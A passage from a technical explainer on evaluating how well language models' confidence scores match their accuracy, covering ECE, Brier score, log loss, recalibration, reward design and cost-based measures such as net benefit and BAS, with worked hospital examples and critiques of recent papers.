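Good average calibration can also hide opposite errors in different groups. System D could be right on 98% of questions about adults and 82% of questions about children. If the test set had equal numbers of each, its ECE would still be 0, because underconfidence on adults would cancel overconfidence on children. A paediatrician who trusted the stated confidence of 0.90 would expect 10% of the answers to be wrong, but 18% would be. Computing ECE separately for each group would reveal the problem, if the test set records the group and contains enough questions from each.

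### Why the bins matter

Opposite errors can also cancel within a single bin. Suppose a system reports 0.92 for 500 answers, of which 98% are right, and 0.98 for another 500, of which 92% are right. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and ECE is 0.06. The system's AUROC is 0.34, worse than guessing, because its more confident answers are wrong more often.

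Using many narrow bins causes the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated system reports confidence of about 0.9 and each bin holds ten answers, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 answers in each bin, the gap is below 0.01. An ECE of 0.07 on a small test may therefore be due to chance.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that estimates from either kind of bin may not converge on the true value as the test set grows. It also lists several proposed corrections for bias, but none solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no method can estimate ECE reliably from a finite test set without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

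One reason is that the true ECE can jump after a tiny change in the scores. Suppose System D starts reporting 0.9001 for its correct answers and 0.8999 for its wrong ones. Both scores still round to 0.90, but accuracy is now 100% at one value and 0% at the other, so the true ECE rises from 0 to 0.18. The ranking also becomes perfect, because every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one.

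Smooth ECE removes this jump by averaging over nearby confidence values instead of cutting the scale into bins. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the calculation, which subtracts each answer's confidence from its correctness label (1 or 0) and places the difference at that confidence on a grid of 1,024 points. It then blurs the differences with a bell-shaped curve, so that errors in opposite directions at nearly the same confidence cancel. Smooth ECE is the average size of the blurred differences. For System D, it is close to 0 both before and after the change.

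The result still depends on the width of the curve, which the tester or an automatic rule chooses. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) proves that a low value on a closely related measure also limits ordinary ECE if accuracy changes gradually with confidence. But smooth ECE, like ordinary ECE, gives System D a perfect score.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score avoids that by scoring each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the correctness label yᵢ:

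Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so a system can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the system reports confidence c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p.

Log loss is also proper. It is the average of −log c for correct answers and −log(1 − c) for wrong ones. The two scores agree on the order of the three systems:

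| Measure | System A | System B | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0825 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| Log loss | 0.210 | 0.367 | 0.325 |

System B does worse than a constant on both proper scores. Splitting its Brier score into parts shows why. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

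Here a is the overall accuracy, so the last term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 for all three systems. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the system separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

Systems A and B both have a resolution of 0.029, and System D has none. System A has a calibration error of 0, so its score is 0.061. System B has a calibration error of 0.033, slightly more than its resolution. Recalibration could bring System B's score down to System A's, but no correction based on confidence alone would help with System D.

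Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier score's sum of squared differences, and no answer can add more than 1. The same answer has a log loss of 4.6, which rises to 9.2 at a confidence of 0.9999 and becomes infinite at 1, so testers usually cap confidence just below 1. *REHEARSE* (2025) uses such a cap in a game designed to make models less overconfident. A model answers questions with stated confidence, and its results go into the prompt for later questions. A wrong answer at 99% loses 187 points. In pilot tests, this scoring gave overconfident models a clearer signal than a score with equal rewards and penalties.

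*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) argues that the Brier score and log loss give only partial information about calibration, because other things affect them too. A system that reports 0.99 for every answer and is right 99% of the time has a Brier score of 0.0099, far better than System A's 0.061, even though it can't identify doubtful answers as System A can. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between test sets of different difficulty. On a single test set, it is useful to compare a system's score with the score it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy, which System B doesn't beat. Neither the Brier score nor log loss is tailored to how serious a particular mistake is, as some other proper scores are.

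### Stretching entropy onto a scale from 0 to 1

Although semantic entropy is not a probability, some recent papers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and then report its ECE. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, do this for several uncertainty scores with the formula

confidence = 1 − (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

where u is the uncertainty score and the other two values are its lower and upper limits. For the vial question, with its entropy of 0.50, the theoretical maximum of 2.30 gives a confidence of 0.78. If the tester instead uses the highest entropy observed in the test set, and that happens to be 1.50, the confidence is 0.67. The model's answers are the same in both cases. ECE then measures how well an arbitrary conversion happens to match accuracy.

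Dong and colleagues argue that computing ECE requires only a score between 0 and 1. To check whether the choice of limits affected their results, they compared theoretical and observed limits on 40 combinations of model and question set. Their own method had the lowest ECE most often either way, in 21 cases with the theoretical limits and 19 with the observed ones, and they describe the agreement as substantial. But the method with the lowest ECE changed in 12 of the 40 cases. They are right that ECE can be computed from any score in that range, but a claim about calibration shouldn't depend on which limits the tester picks.

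In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) converted semantic entropy into a predicted chance of failure using an unspecified "monotonic normalization", and found ECEs as high as 0.926. They also sorted trivia questions by how much the answers varied when they rephrased the question and when they repeated it. The answers that varied least were wrong only 17% of the time but had the worst ECE, 0.635. Taparia and colleagues conclude that the model is often underconfident. For ECE to be that high with so few errors, the average predicted chance of failure for these answers must have been at least 46%, even though they had the lowest entropy. That prediction came from the conversion, since the model never stated a probability.

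These papers' AUROCs don't have this problem, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. To turn entropy into a probability, a tester needs labelled answers that show how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses one set of labelled answers to learn how to adjust a model's confidence, then applies the same adjustment to new answers. Temperature scaling is the simplest common method. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T before that conversion. The tester chooses the T that minimizes log loss on the labelled answers. If T is above 1, the probabilities become less extreme. The method requires access to the logits or to the probabilities of all the options. It can work with a modest amount of data because it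 fits only one number.

Platt scaling has two numbers to fit, a and b, and works with any score s, including entropy:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and finds the step function that best fits the labels. It can correct many more kinds of error, but it needs more data because it estimates each step from only the answers on that step. System B's lowest group contains only 50 answers, so its measured accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

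The next table shows the results of applying all three methods to System B. Temperature scaling here treats each answer as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect". The four group columns show the new confidence values, and each column's heading gives that group's accuracy.

| Method | Right 99% | Right 95% | Right 70% | Right 30% | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.083 | 0.094 |
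| Temperature scaling (T = 1.73) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.097 | 0.084 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.061 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.061 |

Temperature scaling can't repair System B, because dividing by T moves every confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. A group that is right 30% of the time therefore can't get a confidence of 0.30. Lowering that group's confidence also makes the system underconfident on its best answers. The Brier score improves while ECE gets worse, so a tester who looked only at ECE would reject a change that improved the probabilities overall. The results for the other two methods are too optimistic, because the example fits and tests them on the same answers. A fair test would use separate answers for fitting and testing, and a correction that passed it may still fail on new kinds of questions.

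None of the three methods can make System B rank answers better than System A does, because none can reverse the order of two of System B's confidence values. Isotonic regression creates ties, which may raise AUROC slightly if the tied answers were in the wrong order before.

Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options, because the new confidence depends on all the options' probabilities. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 0.63 on one question, with the rest split evenly between two others, and 0.51 on another question with only two options. At a temperature of 2, the 0.63 falls to 0.48 and the 0.51 only to 0.505, so the second question now ranks higher. This could make the ranking better or worse.

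*V-ECE* defines calibration error another way, as how much a system's loss falls after recalibration. With the Brier score as the loss and isotonic regression as the recalibration method, System B's loss falls from 0.094 to 0.061, and the difference of 0.033 is the calibration error found earlier.

### Eighty models on both measures

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and suitable hedging words. Each reply gave up to three confidence scores: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the number it stated, and a second model's estimate based on its hedging, with the stated number removed. They computed AUROC and ten-bin ECE for each score, and the results were similar when the bins held equal numbers of answers.

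On average across all the models, hedging words beat the next best score by about 10% on both measures. But for hedging words, a model's ECE was almost no guide to its AUROC, and in some models the two diverged widely.

| Model | Accuracy | Token probability: ECE / AUROC | Stated number: ECE / AUROC | Hedging words: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
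| Phi-4-reasoning | 92% | 0.219 / 0.640 | 0.075 / 0.578 | 0.064 / 0.601 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.363 / 0.572 | 0.320 / 0.712 | 0.299 / 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 84% | 0.072 / 0.785 | 0.073 / 0.764 | 0.068 / 0.765 |

For GPT-4.1, token probability has the best ECE and the worst AUROC. Phi-4-reasoning's stated confidence resembles System D's. Its ECE of 0.075 is among the lower values in the study, but its AUROC of 0.578 is not much better than guessing. A buyer who compared models by ECE would choose Phi-4-reasoning over GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1's stated confidence is much better at picking out errors.

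Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering improves calibration. For Qwen3-8B, ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.320 to 0.073, probably because the model was right more often while stating about the same confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum is about 0.91 both with and without reasoning. If a hospital's questions were harder, the gap between confidence and accuracy could widen again.

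The accuracy figures may be higher than a user would see, because the researchers dropped replies when they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, and the remaining ones may be easier to get right. They dropped 17% of replies on average, which may explain why the paper puts the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning at 67% in one place and 88% in another.

For the Qwen3 models, the researchers also asked each question ten more times and counted how often the new answers agreed with the original. At 32 billion parameters, this agreement measure had an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.149 for token probability and 0.218 for hedging words. AUROC rose to 0.817 from about 0.70. At 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was almost the same as for hedging words. Across all 80 models, hedging words were better at identifying errors in subjects such as maths and health than in law, history,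 philosophy and psychology.

### What post-training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This stage minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate token probabilities. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became the standard example of a model that lost calibration during post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites it and several other studies for the same effect, and argues that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers.

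The results from Tao and colleagues suggest that the effect of post-training on calibration depends on the kind of confidence. They compared six Qwen3 models before and after post-training and wrote that calibration improved for all three scores, but their full results show that it worsened for token probability. ECE for token probability rose in all six models, by 0.016 to 0.104, while ECE for stated confidence fell in all six, by 0.033 to 0.069. AUROC for token probability rose in five of the six, so post-training mostly improved the ranking but made the values less accurate.

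Rewarding only correct answers pushes a model towards overconfidence. Suppose answer X has a 60% chance of being right, answer Y has a 40% chance, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. A model that writes X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always writes X gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of X towards 1, although X is still right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a reward of 1 or 0 optimizes accuracy but is not a proper scoring rule, so overconfidence is the expected result.

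*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for correct answers and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy improved, but average confidence kept increasing during training and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Existing methods for correcting overconfidence improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat.

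*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, including on data unlike the training examples. Reinforcement learning led to overconfidence because it can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and nearly all of these gave the final decision a high probability.

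It is difficult to check whether the largest commercial models have the same problem. Tao and colleagues report no token-probability figures for the Claude models or for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Users of such models can test only the confidence expressed in the written output, which may be better or worse calibrated than the token probabilities.

### Training for calibrated confidence

The obvious remedy is to include a proper scoring rule in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, in which the model reasons about a question and then writes both an answer and a confidence q. With the Brier score as the scoring rule, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also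 does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The proof that RLCR encourages both accuracy and calibration covers only a particular class of proper scoring rules, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The model would therefore do better to give the wrong answer.

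*ConfTuner* (2025) trains only the confidence that the model writes after its answer. Its loss is a version of the Brier score, applied to the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, such as "70" or "80". The paper proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the true chance of being correct.

For tasks with a fixed list of options, *Narrow Decision Models* describes another approach, which corrects the option probabilities themselves. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities. If the option has probability p, the reward is 1 − p when it is right and −p when it is wrong. An option with a probability of 0.8 therefore earns 0.2 when right and loses 0.8 when wrong, which averages to 0 if it is right 80% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time, the average would be −0.2 and training would lower its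 probability. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as minimizing the Brier score. When the correct answers are known, as they are for the paper's synthetic training data, directly minimizing a proper score gives the same result without the random variation from sampling.

These proofs describe the best possible outcome of training on a given set of questions. They don't guarantee that a real model will reach that outcome, or that its confidence will stay calibrated in a hospital whose questions differ from the training set.

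## Which measures follow from the decision to be made?

The hospital can use its own losses, including those from mistakes, to work out how much confidence an answer needs before release. It can then judge a system by the losses it would have if it followed the system's scores. AUROC, ECE and the Brier score don't take these losses into account.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose reviewing an answer takes a hospital 1 unit of staff time, and releasing a wrong answer causes a loss equivalent to 10 units. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, releasing it causes an average loss of 2 units, so the hospital should review it. If the chance is 5%, the average loss is 0.5 units, so the hospital should release it. The two options are equal at 10%, so the hospital should release answers with confidence above 0.90.

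With System A, this rule releases the top two groups. Their 20 wrong answers cost 200, and reviewing the other 200 answers costs 200, for a total of 400. System B's confidence is never below 0.96, so the hospital releases all 1,000 answers, and the 100 errors cost 1,000, the same as reviewing every answer.

In general, let p be the probability that an answer is right, r the cost of a review and L the cost of a released error. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p)L on average and reviewing it costs r, so release is cheaper when

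p > 1 − r/L

The threshold is 0.80 if a released error is as bad as 5 reviews and 0.99 if it is as bad as 100. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace this approach to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. Chow assigned a separate loss to rejecting a character and chose the decision with the lowest expected loss. Pauker and Kassirer published an equivalent rule for doctors in 1975. A doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and C is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the hospital's answers, B is the 1 review saved by releasing a correct answer, and C is the extra loss, equal to 9 reviews, from releasing a wrong answer instead of reviewing it, so the threshold is again 0.90.

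The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss a fifth, sending a wrong answer to review costs 3 on average, 1 for the review and 2 for missed errors. Review is then worth less, so the threshold falls to 0.875.

The rule also assumes that the confidence values are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.975, System B would release the same 800 answers as System A, at the same cost of 400. System B's miscalibration therefore accounts for the other 600 of its cost to this hospital.

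### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models, uses the threshold itself to express the costs. For N answers and a threshold t,

net benefit = (correct answers released)/N − (wrong answers released)/N × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.90, t/(1 − t) is 9. Compared with reviewing an answer, releasing it saves the cost of one review if it is correct and adds the cost of nine if it is wrong. With System A, 78% of all answers are released and correct, and 2% are released and wrong. Its net benefit is 0.78 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.60, so it saves the hospital 60% of the cost of reviewing everything.

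A decision curve shows net benefit at many thresholds. It also includes releasing everything and reviewing everything, two policies that need no confidence score. Reviewing everything always has a net benefit of 0.

| Cost of a released error, in reviews | Threshold | System A | System B | Release everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
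| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.30 | 0 | −3.00 |

System A beats both simple policies in every row, while System B never beats the better of the two. If a released error counts as much as 20 reviews, a hospital that relies on System B's scores has twice the total loss of one that reviews everything.

### Risk-coverage curves

Much of the research on selective prediction avoids choosing costs by plotting selective risk (the error rate among released answers) against coverage (the share of answers released). For Systems A and B, selective risk is 1% at 50% coverage, 2.5% at 80%, 6.8% at 95% and 10% at full coverage. A hospital with a 1% limit on selective risk would therefore have to review half of the answers.

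The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.022 for Systems A and B if the order within each group is random. System D, which reports 0.90 for everything, has an AURC of 0.10, because its selective risk is about 10% at any coverage. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.005, since a system that answers more than 90% of these questions must give some wrong answers. Excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts this minimum, which gives 0.017 for Systems A and B and 0.095 for System D.

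Unlike AUROC, AURC gets worse when a model makes more errors, so it reflects the quality of the answers as well as the ranking. But it still uses only the order of the confidence values, so it is the same for System A and System B, even though following System B's scores costs the hospital 600 more.

### Confidently wrong answers

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could meet a chosen error limit. The researchers used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Another language model marked the answers. The researchers sampled ten more answers per question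 to calculate semantic entropy, trained an accuracy probe on the model's activations from just before it began to answer, and also combined the two scores.

For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, many answers had an entropy of almost zero, and some of them were wrong. Even the strictest entropy threshold must release either all the answers that score zero or none. If 100 answers had zero entropy and 12 were wrong, tightening the threshold could not bring the error rate below 12%. The probe gave different scores to answers in the zero-entropy group, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

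On BioASQ, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model with entropy-based scores could not get its error rate below 15% without refusing nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered this floor.

Phillips and colleagues use target calibration error (TCE) to measure how well a system meets target error rates. The tester picks a target, finds the loosest threshold that meets it on one set of labelled answers, and applies that threshold to new questions. If the target is 5% and the error rate on the new questions is 12%, the gap is 7 percentage points. TCE is the average gap over targets from 5% to 30%.

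Scores with the same AUROC can have very different TCEs. For the Gemma model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy's TCE was 0.215 and the probe's was 0.074. With semantic entropy, the error rate differed from its target by more than 20 percentage points on average.

TCE also has weaknesses. It penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one equally far above it. A system that releases no answers would be useless to a hospital but not dangerous, yet the researchers score it using the model's error rate on all questions. Gemma got only 17% of the MedicalQA questions right, and six of the seven scores had the same TCE of 0.657, apparently because a system using any of them would release no answers at any target.

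The evidence for the error floor is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedy. Phillips and colleagues report that adding the probe generally helped, and on average it did improve most of the entropy-based scores. But in their full results, combining the probe with semantic entropy gave a lower TCE than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. For Qwen on BioASQ, TCE rose from 0.197 to 0.389. Each pairing had only 150 questions for setting the threshold and 150 for testing it, so when a model answers 60 questions at a 5% target, the result depends on about three errors. The researchers also caution that larger models may fail differently.

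Estienne and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer other scores to entropy for this decision. If all errors are equally bad, the expected loss from releasing an answer depends only on the probability that it is wrong, not on how the remaining probability is spread over other answers. The relevant probability also covers every wording with the same meaning, so for the vial question it is the 0.80 for any way of writing 100 mg, not the 0.76 for the exact text. Using this probability would not remove Qwen's error floor, because when all the samples agree, the share that supports the answer is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

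### Averaging over every threshold

A company that sells one model to many hospitals can't know each hospital's costs. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average over all possible thresholds. Their Behavioral Alignment Score starts from a payoff for each answer at threshold t:

- 1 for releasing a correct answer
- −t/(1 − t) for releasing a wrong answer
- 0 for abstaining

The average of this payoff over a test set is the net benefit at t. BAS is the average net benefit over all t from 0 to 1, so it equals the area under the decision curve.

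An answer with confidence s passes every threshold up to s. If it is correct, it earns 1 at each of them, for a total of s. If it is wrong, its total is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer with confidence 0.5 therefore scores −0.19, and one with confidence 0.99 scores −3.6. BAS is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the reported confidence s equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p.

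A BAS of 1 is perfect, and a system that never answers gets 0. BAS is 0.77 for System A, 0.63 for System B and 0.67 for System D. System B does worse than a constant confidence would, as it does on the Brier score and log loss.

Unlike log loss and the Brier score, BAS penalizes underconfidence much less than overconfidence. Suppose a system gives one right answer and one wrong one. Reporting 0.999 for both gives the same log loss (3.45) and Brier score (0.50) as reporting 0.001 for both. But BAS is −2.45 in the first case and almost 0 in the second, because a system that reports low confidence in every answer withholds nearly all of them and does little harm.

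### What BAS found in twelve models

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to state a confidence with each answer on three tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical exams), and 60 competition maths problems from AIME.

On SimpleQA, all twelve models had a negative BAS, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. On average over the thresholds, a user who took the models' stated confidence at face value would have done better to ignore the models.

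The usual measures can miss this. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had similar accuracies (19% and 20%), ECEs (0.68 and 0.69) and AURCs (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

The results on MedQA look much better, with every model above zero, but much of that comes from accuracy. The last column of the next table shows the BAS each model would get if it reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

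| Model on MedQA | Accuracy | BAS | BAS with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 75.3% | 0.51 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence scored no better on BAS than a constant confidence would, and Phi-4's scored worse. Mistral Large was the least accurate of the four models, but its stated confidence improved the most on a constant. The reported margins of error on BAS range from ±0.03 to ±0.07, so DeepSeek-R1's small advantage over a constant may be due to chance.

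Isotonic regression raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02, and 50 labelled answers were enough to get most of the improvement for another model. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of recalibration as a simple way to reduce overconfidence. But Llama would also have scored about 0.02 by reporting 19% confidence for every answer. Recalibration removed the harm done by overconfidence, while leaving confidence scores that would hardly help a user choose which answers to trust.

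Prompting Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each also improved its BAS, which rose to −0.25, while its accuracy and AURC stayed about the same.

The most negative scores partly reflect where the researchers capped confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would have a BAS of minus infinity, so they set the cap at 0.9999, which limits the penalty to 8.2. A cap of 0.999 would have limited it to 5.9. The cap affects scores for models that often report a confidence of 1, such as GPT-4o on the maths problems, where its accuracy was 12% and its BAS was −5.06.

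### When the cost of review is unknown

Estienne and colleagues start from the same decision but fix a different cost. In their measure, the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems (ECUAS), releasing a wrong answer always has a cost of 1, and reviewing an answer has a cost of γ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Let u = 1 − s be the uncertainty, and let e be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If γ is below u, the user reviews the answer and the cost is γ. Otherwise the user releases it and the cost is e.

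ECUAS averages these costs over γ, with a parameter n that controls how much weight each value of γ gets. For generated text, where the number of possible answers has no practical limit, the cost of one answer is

(n + 1) × [∫₀ᵘ γⁿ dγ + e ∫ᵤ¹ γⁿ⁻¹ dγ]

With n = 0, this becomes u − e ln u. Substituting 1 − s for u gives 1 − s for a correct answer and 1 − s − ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. These are 1 minus the two BAS payoffs, so

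ECUAS with n = 0 is 1 − BAS

With n = 1, the cost is u² + 2e(1 − u). That is (1 − s)² for a correct answer and (1 − s)² + 2s, or 1 + s², for a wrong one. The Brier score assigns (1 − s)² and s² to the same answers, so the only difference is an extra 1 for each wrong answer, and

ECUAS with n = 1 is the Brier score + the error rate

For the product of token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published Brier score was 0.063 and the error rate was 0.119. ECUAS with n = 1 was 0.182, which is the sum of the two.

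A model that always gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score of 0. Because ECUAS adds the error rate, the same model has an ECUAS of 1, as does a system whose answers all go to review. ECUAS can therefore compare models that give different answers, which a Brier score calculated only from confidence cannot do fairly.

BAS sets the penalty for a review at 1, so the penalty for an error, 1/(1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. ECUAS with n = 1 keeps the penalty for an error fixed and instead lowers the penalty for a review as t rises. Both spread the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, but this difference in scale gives users for whom an error is much worse than a review far more influence on BAS than on ECUAS.

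This can reverse a comparison. Estienne and colleagues marked answers to 455 TriviaQA questions by hand, because they had found that automatic marks were often wrong. They got these results for two confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Measure (lower is better) | Product of token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| AURC | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| ECUAS, n = 0 | 0.213 | 0.503 |
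| ECUAS, n = 1 | 0.121 | 0.113 |

Stated confidence does slightly better on ECUAS with n = 1 and far worse with n = 0, with almost no difference in AURC. At an error rate of 6%, there are fewer than 30 wrong answers, so a few errors with a stated confidence near 100% could account for most of the gap. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when releasing an error could have severe consequences. As n grows, ECUAS approaches the plain error rate and confidence matters less.

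They also state that ECUAS may be the wrong measure if users plan to find the best threshold from labelled data and don't need confidence values they can read as probabilities. For these users, ECUAS penalizes miscalibration that would do them no harm. A hospital that used System B with a threshold of 0.975 would be in this position.

### Stating the penalty in the test

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models keep inventing facts after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates.

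The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions, along with the scoring rule: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. BAS and net benefit are based on the same rule. Under it, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 points at 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

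Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 200, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 40 right. Ordinary scoring gives 800 points to the model that abstains and 840 to the one that guesses. With a target of 0.75, each error loses 3 points, so the model that guesses loses 480 points for its 160 errors and ends up with 360, while the other still has 800.

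Kalai and colleagues want the tests that already dominate leaderboards to use this scoring. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts would not be enough, because developers would still optimize their models for the main tests, which reward guessing.

The proposal differs slightly from BAS because it tests whether the model itself decides correctly when to answer, which matters in a chat window where no software applies a threshold. But a single target shows only whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above that target and abstains when it is below, and each new target requires another run. A numerical confidence can be checked against every threshold after one run.

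### When people disagree about the costs

All of these measures depend on how many reviews a released error is worth. Nobody can say exactly, and doctors, patients and insurers may give very different answers. A decision curve shows whether their disagreement affects the choice of system. In the earlier table, System A beats System B whether a released error is worth 2 reviews or 40, so the hospital can choose System A without settling the question.

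The choice between Systems A and C is harder because it depends on how bad a released error is compared with a review. If both systems report the measured accuracy of each group as their confidence, they do equally well when one released error is as bad as 13 reviews. People who equate an error with anywhere between 5 and 12 reviews can agree on System C, but if one person says 10 and another says 20, they have to resolve the disagreement before they can choose.

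### When some errors are worse than others

The calculations so far give every error the same cost. Suppose 60 of the 300 answers in System A's second group are about drug doses, and a released dose error costs 100 instead of 10. System A gives these answers a confidence of 0.95, and 3 of them are wrong. Releasing all 60 costs 300, while reviewing them costs 60. The hospital should review the dose answers and still release the other answers that have a confidence of 0.95.

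Separate thresholds can handle this, at 0.90 for ordinary questions and 0.99 for doses. They work only if the confidence is calibrated within each type of question.

The possible errors on a single question can also differ in severity. A model might be 95% sure that a dose is 100 mg. If the correct dose is actually 90 mg, the error may do little harm, but if it is 10 mg, the patient could get ten times the right dose. The general form of ECUAS covers such cases by redefining uncertainty as expected harm. It multiplies the probability of each possible correct answer by the harm the model's answer would do in that case, then adds up the results. A user cannot calculate this from a reported confidence of 0.95 alone. Estienne and colleagues leave the choice of harms to others and treat all errors as equally bad in their experiments.

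### When the average includes irrelevant thresholds

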